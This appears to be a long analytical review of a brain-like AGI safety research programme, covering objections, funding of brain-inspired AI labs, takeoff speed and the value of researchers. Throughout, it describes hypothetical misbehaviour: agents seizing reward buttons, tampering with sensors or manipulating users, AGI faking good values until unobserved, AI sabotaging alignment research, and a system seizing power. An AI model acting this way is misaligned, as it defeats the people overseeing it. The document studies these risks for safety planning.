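Researchers also disagree about how many inborn drives there are. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* discusses Byrnes's disagreement with Cannell, who also compares brains with AI, about how complex these drives are. Elsewhere, one commenter argued that human-level learning needs only curiosity and a drive to gain influence over one's surroundings, since the real world, unlike an Atari game, has no score. Byrnes doubts that any simple theory explains human social emotions, but he thinks it possible that two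 or three circuits account for most of what matters and another 500 add only details. The number matters because neuroscientists might realistically work out three circuits but would struggle with 500.

Another reader suggested that children might pick up much of their social behaviour from culture rather than through rewards. Byrnes found the comment hard to answer because he rejects many claims that developmental psychologists widely accept. He may be right to reject them, but a reply from a developmental psychologist would be very useful. If children do learn most of their social behaviour from culture, an AGI could have well-designed drives and still lack what children get from growing up among people.

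On current evidence, the broad division between learned and inborn systems is plausible, but the account of social instincts is mostly conjecture. The warning about brain-like AGI depends less on the neuroscience than the proposed remedy does. An agent that wants its approval button pressed has a motive to seize the button however the human hypothalamus works, whereas copying human compassion into an AI requires a correct account of that compassion.

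### Human instincts also produce cruelty

People with ordinary social instincts have taken part in massacres, and many more have spent their lives pursuing status. An AGI with the same instincts might do the same, with far more power. No outside critic seems to have published this objection at length, but Byrnes has made much of it himself. His two posts on social drives are subtitled "from compassion to dehumanization" and "from norm-enforcement to status-seeking", each pairing something admirable with something dangerous.

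One drive could plausibly produce both helpful and harmful behavior. Someone who feels bad at the thought of a stranger's suffering can help him or stop thinking of him as someone who matters. Someone who enjoys admiration can earn it by keeping promises or by humiliating a rival.

Compassion and spite are closely related in Byrnes's model of the brain, which makes social-instinct AGI harder to design. If they share most of their machinery, removing spite might damage compassion. If they differ only in something simple, such as whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, programmers might be able to fix that setting. Nobody can tell which is true without a more detailed theory.

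Byrnes mainly replies by pointing to the precedent of the few people who turn out wise and kind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if people can't, humanity is doomed anyway.

The reply shows that a good outcome is possible, but a developer also needs to know how likely it is. A few wise people among billions would be a poor success rate. People also live among others who differ from them, while copies of an AGI may all share the same faults. To use invented numbers, if a set of drives had a 90 per cent chance of producing a decent adult, about 900 people in a town of 1,000 would be decent, and they could restrain the rest. A company that trained one AGI with those drives and ran 1,000 copies would have a 90 per cent chance that all of them were decent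 and a 10 per cent chance that none were.

Marblestone mentions a more hopeful precedent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a mother who is much more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this "wacky-sounding idea" into a research programme, though still a speculative one. But mothers usually favour their own children, so designers would have to decide whom the AGI should treat as its child. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

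Byrnes concedes much of this objection. He doubts that human instincts would work well in a mind much faster and more powerful than the people around it. In one exchange about giving AGI human-like moral instincts, he defended the idea as perhaps the least bad plausible plan, and the other person still thought he was too optimistic. He now sees his two design aims as points on a spectrum and says he dislikes the whole spectrum. He thinks social-instinct AGI looks better if AGIs are conscious or will succeed humanity, but he isn't sure of that.

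### Language models may reach AGI first

A researcher could accept everything Byrnes says about brains and still think he is preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Marblestone explains that many AI researchers believe a large enough language model could manage without continuous learning or a world model built into its design. If they are right, he says, Byrnes's theory isn't very relevant to AI safety.

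A commenter in a discussion of AGI timelines agreed that some brain-like algorithm must exist that learns from less data than language models and pursues goals better. But they saw no reason to expect anyone to discover it within five years, unless language models had already set off runaway progress. In that case, the systems that Byrnes wants to make safe would arrive only after other AIs had changed the world.

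Byrnes's "diplomatic" reply is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so safety researchers should prepare for several possibilities, and far fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AGI. His "undiplomatic" reply is that he expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI. At the end of 2025 he admitted that they were still improving, and joked that they would stop "any day now."

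The diplomatic reply is much stronger because it requires only that brain-like AGI be a serious possibility. It requires more if language models might come first, because the research would then be useful only if brain-like systems still posed a danger afterwards or some of the results also applied to language models. This objection is about how likely Byrnes's scenario is, so someone who finds it convincing might never need to judge the quality of his research.

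### The results may come too late

Marblestone thinks that testing and refining the theory would take several very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and that even these would probably take more than a few years to produce results. He doesn't present this as a reason to abandon the work. Nobody seems to have written up in full the objection that the programme may be too slow to influence how anyone builds AGI, but his estimate is the best available basis for it.

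Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly once someone found the right algorithm, leaving developers little time to start safety research then. He also doubts that companies will ever have an immediate commercial reason to do the most important alignment work. If he is right, somebody would have to finish much of that work in advance, without customers.

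Byrnes thinks the research could still be useful once trial and error stops being a safe way to choose a reward function. Developers may then search the literature for a better one, and he wants them to find clear explanations and workable ideas there. This will only help if they notice the danger early enough to look.

Byrnes says he finds neuroscience easier than alignment because plenty of experimental evidence already exists and he knows that every question has an answer. Neither is true of making a brain-like AGI safe, since nobody has built one and the problem may have no solution. During 2025 he kept a list of things he had learned since the previous year, partly to keep his spirits up. The list grew long, but he ended the year without a plan he believed in.

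Marblestone hopes partial knowledge would be enough to help. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, such as prairie voles, which usually form lasting pairs, and meadow voles, which usually don't. Such a study could show how a change in a circuit changes social behaviour long before anyone maps a human brain. It might still take years, so the objection applies most strongly to the neuroscience, since researchers can already test ideas about reward functions on small artificial agents.

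### Publication may speed up AGI

Byrnes tells commenters who worry about publication that most of the danger comes from findings about how the brain learns, not about its social drives. He thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm more powerful than language models and that nobody yet knows how it works.

Marblestone's essay, however, implies that some of the findings Byrnes is readiest to publish could make AI more capable, although Marblestone doesn't discuss the risk of publishing. He thinks AI researchers have substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but can still learn surprising things about training signals from neuroscience. For example, young animals evolved to be rewarded by play and exploration, which teach them skills they will need later, and human children evolved to pay attention to faces and voices, which helps them learn language.

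Compassion and curiosity probably need separate treatment, because an AGI could be capable without compassion but probably not without curiosity. A paper on why people feel guilty would probably have little commercial use for a developer, while one on the circuits that guide an infant's attention might help both safety researchers and anyone trying to build AGI. Byrnes would have to judge such findings individually, as he says he would. Nobody seems to have estimated how much his publications have sped anything up, and the effect may well be negligible.

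### Rejection and lack of examination

Few people are well placed to review the whole programme, because few researchers study both AI safety and the hypothalamus. Marblestone mentions Byrnes and Beren Millidge as part of a small group who have tried to connect this picture of the brain with AI alignment. In 2025 Byrnes argued at length on Twitter with the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, but the argument was about the economics of superintelligence, and Byrnes doesn't think he changed Kording's mind.

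Researchers also have reasons to ignore the programme without reading its fifteen posts or judging its merits. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says alignment is much harder than most people working on language models believe, though less hopeless than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, thinks. Researchers reassured by today's chatbots may see no need for a new programme, while those as pessimistic as Yudkowsky may doubt that any technical programme will work in time.

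Some researchers may have read the series, found it unconvincing and said nothing. Byrnes writes that practically everyone in AI safety thinks many others in the field are doing work that would make matters worse even if it succeeded, and he assumes some of them think this about his work. Such private opinions could affect who joins or funds him without appearing in a list of critiques, and they would be very hard to distinguish from indifference.

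If several qualified people had studied the programme and found a fatal flaw, anyone asking for more money would have to answer them. As it is, a funder who wanted an expert verdict would probably have to commission one. She could pay a neuroscientist and a reinforcement learning researcher to spend a few months reviewing the second to seventh posts, which contain the neuroscience, and publish their findings. That would cost far less than a brain-mapping project, and if the account of the brain proved badly wrong, she could avoid funding research that depends on it.

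## Investment in building brain-inspired AI, and how likely this route is

The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, is also spending heavily on trying to build an AI that works like the brain. In December 2025 it announced that the neuroscientist Doris Tsao would lead a new brain research programme, with at least $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). In February 2026 Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and co-founded Astera, announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George was leaving Google DeepMind to run Astera's AGI research, which would get over $1 billion in the coming decade (McCaleb, 2026).

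The two sums appear to be separate. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, describes the $600 million as coming on top of the $1 billion, so the total is at least $1.6 billion. Forbes also reported that George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026, but Astera's own announcement gives no hiring figure.

### From mouse brains to software

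In the first step of Tsao's programme, her colleagues plan to fit mice with tiny brain-computer interfaces and record their neural activity during simple tasks such as finding their way through a maze. This should produce a library that matches patterns of activity to what the mouse perceives and does. Astera intends to extend the experiments to monkeys and people.

Tsao is known for working out how the brain represents faces and objects. Her theory is that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. Recordings alone can't confirm this, because a pattern of neural activity may accompany a perception without producing it, so her team also wants to write patterns into the brain. If the theory is right, researchers could write directions to an unfamiliar maze into an animal's brain, and it would take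 the correct turns. Astera acknowledges that the theory is still a hypothesis.

George's engineers would then use any principles that emerge to design new AI systems, and the problems they met would suggest further experiments. His research lead, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, works on world models with several layers of hidden variables. The lowest layer might represent edges and colours, a higher one might represent a door, and a still higher one might represent the way out of the building. An agent with such a model could plan in large steps without predicting every movement of its legs.

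George has worked on brain-inspired AI for most of his career. At Numenta he helped develop a theory of how the cortex learns. At Vicarious, which Alphabet later bought, he built software that solved the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots, using about as few examples as a person would need. These are real achievements, but they are a long way from AGI.

Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six research questions, including how an agent keeps learning in a changing environment, how planning arises, and how the structure of the neocortex could help engineers build systems that learn from little data. In Byrnes's terms, all six concern the Learning Subsystem. One is about how an agent connects a given reward with the actions that earned it, but a team could answer all six without learning what to put in the reward function. McCaleb told Forbes that today's models lack motivation, so he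 may want his researchers to study it, but none of the six questions covers it.

### Astera's safety policy

The policy is brief. Astera's *AI Safety* commits the institute to keep assessing potential harms as its research advances and to evaluate carefully the possible consequences of releasing code or publishing results. An earlier version, in Astera's *Charting a path towards thinking machines*, similarly promised to consider the safety implications "before releasing source code or publishing results". Neither version names who decides, what kind of result Astera would withhold, or any outside reviewer, so an outsider would struggle to show that Astera had broken either promise.

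The policy may also conflict with Astera's strong commitment to openness. McCaleb thinks AGI research goes better when insights are shared across the field than when one organisation keeps them to itself. If George's team discovered how the cortex learns from a handful of examples, an open-science institute would normally be proud to publish the result, but Byrnes considers findings of that kind the most dangerous to publish. Astera doesn't explain which principle would take priority.

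Astera could at least keep a secret more easily than a university laboratory could, because its researchers don't need publications to secure their funding. They also have no investors waiting for a demonstration. George told Forbes that start-ups have to worry about their next funding round and the demo they need to secure it.

Astera argues that its research could make AI safer by revealing which designs are dangerous. If it found that one brain-like approach was much riskier than another, developers elsewhere might change their plans. This is a reasonable hope, but Astera would have to publicise results that might count against its own programme. Astera's largest safety effort, Simplex, is developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally and is now applying its methods to leading AI models. Astera's description of this work doesn't include Simplex's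 budget.

### Would a brain-like AI be easier to understand?

McCaleb gives another reason to think his route is safer. Today's models are enormous and opaque, and he told Forbes that if an AI works more like a human brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it". George also hopes for systems that are easier to control.

McCaleb has a point about today's models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled his essay on GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading language model, "An Alien Mind." (The model has no connection with the institute.) According to *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* in Tom's Hardware, he describes AI as grown more than designed, with results that often surprise its developers.

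Brains are also hard to understand. Tsao needs $600 million and ten years to try to decode one, and people deceive each other every day despite having nearly identical brains. If her theory of units and rules is correct, engineers could perhaps build an AI whose thoughts they could read like sentences, which would be a big improvement on millions of unlabelled entries. But the theory is still untested in brains, and applying it to software is a further guess.

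In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls the comparison with language models a "red herring", without mentioning McCaleb. His objections to relying on interpretability would still apply even if a brain-like AGI were easier to interpret than a language model.

Understanding how an AGI works also doesn't ensure that its goals are acceptable. Good interpretability tools might let programmers discover that an AGI doesn't care about anyone's welfare in time to switch it off, but the programmers would then need a better reward function, which the tools can't provide.

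### LeCun's and Silver's companies

Astera is a philanthropic project, but investors have also put billions into companies whose founders want to get beyond language models.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI had raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI had about a dozen employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*.

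That was Europe's largest seed round for just under seven weeks. Then, in April, Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Silver led the reinforcement learning group at DeepMind and helped create AlphaGo. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that by September he had brought in six more "cofounders", several of them from DeepMind.

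| Effort | Announced money | What it shares with brain-like AGI | What is missing or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astera | Over $1 billion over ten years for AGI, and at least $600 million for neuroscience | Ideas from the brain, continual learning, world models, learning from reward | Inborn social drives |
| AMI | $1.03 billion raised | World models, lasting memory, planning | A central role for reward, social drives |
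| Ineffable | $1.1 billion raised | Learning from reward, continual learning, no imitation of human text | Ideas from neuroscience, social drives |

AMI aims to build systems that understand the physical world and have lasting memory, as Smith (2025) described in Fortune. LeCun's 2022 design paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is closer to Byrnes's picture than the company's publicity suggests. The agent it describes has built-in costs, which work roughly like inborn drives, and a trained "critic" that predicts those costs, much as a Thought Assessor predicts a signal from the brainstem. But LeCun has long wanted AI to learn mostly by predicting what it observes, with reward in a minor role, and AMI may not follow the 2022 design closely.

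Ineffable is almost the reverse. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, one of Ineffable's main investors. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They say its agent will learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, starting with basic movements. That is exactly the kind of learner Byrnes worries about. Silver might reinvent the brain's principles even though he doesn't seem to be copying it.

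The British government has also invested in Ineffable, through its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* doesn't disclose the amount, but the fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million. The press release compares the company's algorithms to the way people learn, and Sovereign AI (2026) adds that they will learn continuously. Neither announcement discusses safety or explains what the agent will be rewarded for. However, another part of the government runs the Alignment Project.

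Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has started a similar venture, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They disagree with part of Ineffable's approach, at least as its investors describe it. Huang and Lin write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. The two founders argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the real world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning for as long as it operates.

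If they are right, safety testing gets harder. Byrnes compares the training environment to a childhood home. Parents can shape a child's behaviour while she lives with them, but after years in a distant city she settles into whatever habits suit her there. An agent that behaved well in the laboratory could likewise change in the real world, where nobody designs its environment.

### The "Era of Experience" exchange

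In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect the most capable AIs to learn mainly from their own experience, and propose rewards based on measurable facts about the world. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, its reward might be based on her heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. She could also report how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust how it combined these measurements accordingly.

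Byrnes answered them in a post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI may well take this form but strongly disagrees that they know how to make it safe. The problem is much the same as with the approval button. An agent that seeks good readings could coach its user or tamper with her watch. If its goal is for her to report satisfaction, it has a reason to manipulate her once it is skilled enough to do so.

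Silver and Sutton argue that people can prevent runaway goals by correcting the reward function as they go. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would pick up signs of human concern and change its goal long before it used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes expects such corrections to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee them, and experiments on today's agents can't settle whether he is right.

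### Comparing the budgets

Most of these sums shouldn't be compared with spending on safety, because some are valuations rather than budgets, and AMI and Ineffable may take years to spend what they have raised. Astera's AGI programme comes closest to a fair comparison, because its funding pays for research over a stated period. Its $1 billion over ten years averages $100 million a year, at least 66 times Byrnes's upper estimate of $1.5 million a year for technical safety research unrelated to language models. The ratio falls to about 17 if guaranteed-safe AI is included in the safety spending.

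Both ratios are rough, because Astera may spend much less than $100 million in the early years and some of its engineers' work may improve safety. Comparing head counts avoids some of these problems. If George reaches his target of 30 researchers, he will have six to thirty times as many people as Arb Research counted in brain-like AGI safety in 2025.

### Which route comes first

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. Byrnes cares about what AI still can't do, not where the line for AGI falls. His example is founding a company and building it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human help. In January he wrote that language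 models fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

He thinks people impressed by exam results confuse intelligence with book smarts. Humans invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy from nothing. He doubts that billions of today's language models could do the same in thousands of years, since they can't invent language unless their training data already contains it. The argument is vivid but a little unfair, because a company hoping to automate science only needs a model that can build on what people already know.

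In his 2022 paper, LeCun makes a related argument about how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The teenager already understands that cars don't pass through walls, so she can learn the rest with few crashes. LeCun concludes that AI needs a similar understanding of the world before it can learn new skills quickly.

The best evidence against both of them comes from a test called ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a different harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. These scores are stronger evidence than Astra's ability to finish the video game Portal in a few hours, because the model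 may have been trained on years of online advice about Portal.

The gap between the two scores also bears on the argument about continual learning. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, so it relies on stored text or reasoning to remember what it has learned on the job. The higher score suggests that good notes can compensate for much of this limitation. But notes may not be enough for running a company, where people learn things over several years that are hard to write down. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports no consensus on whether current designs can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning, world models and inventing new concepts.

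Even if LeCun is right that language models learn inefficiently, they could still reach AGI first. Genewein estimates that each year, chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and training algorithms have become three to six times as efficient. Over ten years at those rates, better chips alone would make computing about 58 times cheaper, and adding the lower figure for algorithms would bring the total improvement to more than three million times. A newcomer would also benefit from better chips, but might have to rediscover many of the algorithmic improvements, which engineers developed for existing models. However, developers of language models are running short of good data, and Genewein thinks the returns from making models bigger are falling. Byrnes and his opponents disagree about whether these limits will stop language models before AGI.

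The record of the alternatives is mixed. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without studying any human games, but it had a perfect simulator and an unambiguous score, and scientists have neither. Sovereign AI's head of ventures cites AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, as another of Silver's successes. But AlphaProof was built by improving a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence for combining the two methods than for using reinforcement learning alone.

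That combination may well be the most likely route. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that AGI would need many medium-sized breakthroughs rather than a single big one. Developers could add lasting memory to a language model, then a better way of learning from experience, while training it more and more with reward. After enough of these changes, most of its behaviour might come from reward and hardly any from imitating people. The model would then have the dangers Byrnes describes. It would have become a brain-like AGI at no obvious point, and perhaps without its developers ever deciding to build one.

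Language models could also lead to brain-like AGI by helping to invent it. Genewein discusses AI that improves its own code, learning algorithms and chips. Such an AI might find the missing algorithm sooner than Tsao and George would. In that case, language models would come first, but brain-like systems might follow soon afterwards.

None of these researchers seems to have published a probability that brain-like AGI will come first. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or 2031 to 2051 counting from January 2026, but adds that it might take more or less time. Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he doesn't estimate how soon anyone will supply the rest.

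The investments don't establish how likely this route is to succeed either. If success would make Ineffable worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), about a 0.5 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify its $5.1 billion valuation. Astera chose its approach partly because other funders neglect it, so its funding is even weaker evidence that the approach will succeed.

On the evidence so far, a language model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning looks more likely than an agent built from scratch on the brain's principles to reach AGI first. It would be reasonable to revise that view if an agent like Silver's, with no pretraining, started to match language models at something other than a game.

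## Arguments about what follows if brain-like AGI arrives while few work on its safety

Byrnes's case for starting safety research early depends on a forecast of how fast brain-like AGI would advance. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes a small team that discovers how the cortex learns. Their program needs so little computing power and further engineering that it becomes superintelligent, far better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field, before most people have heard of it. In this scenario, almost no time remains for safety research, and existing safety research on language models mostly doesn't apply.

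The evidence for these claims is theoretical, as is most of the evidence against them. Both sides argue from brains, game-playing programs and the history of AI. Byrnes doesn't expect to convert sceptics and mainly wants to show that the scenario is coherent.

### Finding the missing method

Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that there is a learning algorithm to find. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming and rockets without any redesign of that brain. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories disagree and the simulations based on them are toy models.

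One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden, overdue breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to make, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Examples like this show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for years, but they don't show that the brain's algorithm is simple.

A commenter on the post suggested that the brain might depend on, say, twenty innovations, each hard to discover. Because evolution proceeds by small improvements, the commenter argued, each innovation should have been useful by itself, and engineers would probably build many half-working versions along the way. Another commenter replied that inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last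 part is in place. Nobody knows which argument fits neuroscience better.

The team may not be small, either. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how soon a discovery as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In the version that matches his numbers, if T years have passed since the last such discovery, the chance of another within t years is:

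t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important discovery within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 per cent. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. The rule contains no information about brains, and the result depends on which past discoveries count as comparable.

Alexander expects the large AI companies to adopt a new method quickly because they already own enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. This supports Byrnes's view on speed, but not his scenario of a few people building AGI in a basement with a gaming computer. Astera's well-funded AGI programme is also very different from that scenario. A well-known organisation would be easier to advise and regulate than an obscure one, but it would still need to know what reward function to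 write.

### How fast abilities would rise

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level system and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. He is comparing it with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his estimate is about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, for a couple of weeks. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, ten H100s would perform 1.2 × 10²² in two weeks, which roughly matches his estimate. One commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost around $13,000.

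He also expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take very little engineering, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Astera's planned team of 30 could do 30 person-years of work in one year. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same transition.

His reason is that language models get a head start by imitating people, while a brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, its makers would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. The makers of a brain-like program could also improve it in obvious ways, by adding neurons, speeding it up or copying it.

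Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and he notes that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. Language models also have a simple core, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took years of engineering. He expects the first version of any new method to be weak and expensive to run, using a large cluster of chips and perhaps combined with a language model.

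Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. He argues that someone who reflexively repeated what another person said would learn less than someone who asked what it meant. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers could find some way to use human data even if the brain doesn't use it that way. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because developers already combine imitation with reward and would have strong commercial reasons to try the same with a new method.

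Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's claim is much broader, allowing up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of one at some point before AI becomes wildly superhuman. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate such jumps. A funder could reject the small-team scenario and still think a 10 per cent chance of a two-year jump was worth preparing for.

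### How much time would be left

If Byrnes is right, the public might get no warning. A company would have little reason to sell an early version while its engineers could quickly make a much better one, and its costs would be so low that it wouldn't need the revenue. A single training run might take the system from irrelevant to superintelligent. The developers could go slowly only if they kept the method secret and had a long lead over everyone else, and Byrnes thinks going slowly would gain months at best.

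A commenter hoped that brain-like AGI systems would "learn badly before they learn well". People who watched a clumsy program improve from week to week might take the danger seriously before it became capable. This is plausible, especially if early versions are expensive, and those versions would give safety researchers something to experiment on. But they would help only if someone outside the development team could see the program improving.

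Byrnes's proposed remedy, a safe reward function, would protect people only from the groups that used it, and he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method is known. He also thinks the first such system could gain enough power to stop all later ones, so the first team's choice of reward function might matter far more than anyone else's. Good advice to that team would then be extremely valuable, but everyone else would depend on the team following it.

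### A model of late hiring

Safety research could expand quickly after a breakthrough, and a simple model shows when that would be enough. Suppose that useful work equals the square root of the number of researchers, n, times the number of years, t:

work = √n × t

The square root allows for duplicated effort, so four people do only twice as much as one. Three people working for five years produce √3 × 5, or 8.7 units. If funders wait and hire 300 people for the final year, that group produces √300 × 1, or 17.3 units. If the problem needs 15 units, only the late group solves it.

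All these numbers are illustrative. With six months of warning instead of a year, the two groups tie at 8.7. With three months, the late group reaches only 4.3. The newcomers would also have to learn the subject, and if that took half the year, they would again do no better than the original three.

Now suppose the problem has four steps that each take a year and must be done in order. Researchers might have to explain a human drive, turn the explanation into a reward function, train agents with it, and then revise the theory based on how the agents turned out. People who join in the last year can complete only one step, however many of them there are. The three who started early can complete all four with a year to spare, if three people are enough for each step.

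With a year of warning, the outcome therefore depends on whether the steps have to happen in order, and there is little evidence about that. Byrnes's sketch of social instincts took more than two years, but several people could have followed his unproductive leads at once. Training may not be a bottleneck either, since he expects it to take a couple of weeks. Theory looks harder to speed up, because people often can't ask the next question until they understand the last answer.

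Funders can support both groups. Three people who had spent five years on the problem could tell 300 newcomers which ideas had failed and which experiments to run first. The model leaves out this benefit, which may be the best reason to fund the three.

### The value of one more researcher

A newcomer choosing between safety work on brain-like AGI and on language models might instead compare how much one more researcher would add to each. Suppose the value of safety work on a route to AGI is p log n, where p is the probability that AGI arrives by that route and n is the number of researchers working on its safety. One more researcher then adds about p/n.

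For illustration, give brain-like AGI a probability of 0.1 and three safety researchers, and give language models a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 researchers. The newcomer adds 0.1/3, or about 0.033, on brain-like AGI and 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009, on language models. The ratio is about 37. (The approximation is a little generous for such a small group. Adding a whole fourth person gives a ratio of 32.)

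That looks overwhelming, but other reasonable assumptions shrink it quickly.

| Assumption | Advantage of working on brain-like AGI |
|---|---|
| As above | 37 times |
| The work is a tenth as tractable | 3.7 times |
| The work is a tenth as tractable, and only half of it is possible in advance | 1.9 times |
| Brain-like AGI has a probability of 0.01, and language models 0.99 | 3.4 times |
| Value grows with the square root of n, not its logarithm | 2 times |

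The last row matters most because the hiring model used a square root. A logarithm strongly favors small fields, since every doubling of the field adds the same value and the second researcher therefore contributes as much as the 501st to the 1,000th combined. If the square root is more realistic, the expected advantage is about 2, and it disappears if work on brain-like AGI is half as tractable.

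Tractability is hard to judge. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that programmers will be able to write an AGI's drives directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by selecting the genes that produce the drives. He also thinks a powerful agent could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, like someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend and uses all her intelligence to be one. These are reasons to think a solution might exist, but they give much less reason to expect that a fourth researcher would find it.

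The calculation also treats the two routes as separate. Research on reward functions could help with both, which would make it more valuable than the table suggests. Accounting for this overlap would add much less to the value of a theory of the hypothalamus.

### Language models might do the research

Perhaps nobody needs to hire 300 people, because AI systems could do the missing research when it is needed. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and data that would reduce it without much harm to the model's general abilities.

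The best methods reduced the faults significantly. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. The team then gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the human methods did worse than the best automated ones. The agents didn't get better results when they started from the humans' ideas.

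This is impressive, but the study covers only faults that people had already defined and could measure. Nobody has a test that distinguishes a brain-like AGI that cares about people from one that is waiting until it can't be caught. The researchers also had very little time, with eight hours and one attempt each to produce a method. The agents could build on decent behaviour from pretraining, which a brain-like AGI would lack.

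*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why less clearly defined problems may be much harder to automate. AIs doing the research might sabotage it, or they might fail to find a solution, though people would then at least know they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third danger, that the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then go ahead with the next system, wrongly confident that it was safe. The paper argues that this is likely because alignment includes important "fuzzy tasks", many of which are hard to supervise.

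An AI could write a fluent but wrong theory of human compassion in an afternoon, and hardly anyone could spot the mistake. Automated research may therefore make human experts on brain-like AGI more valuable, at least as reviewers.

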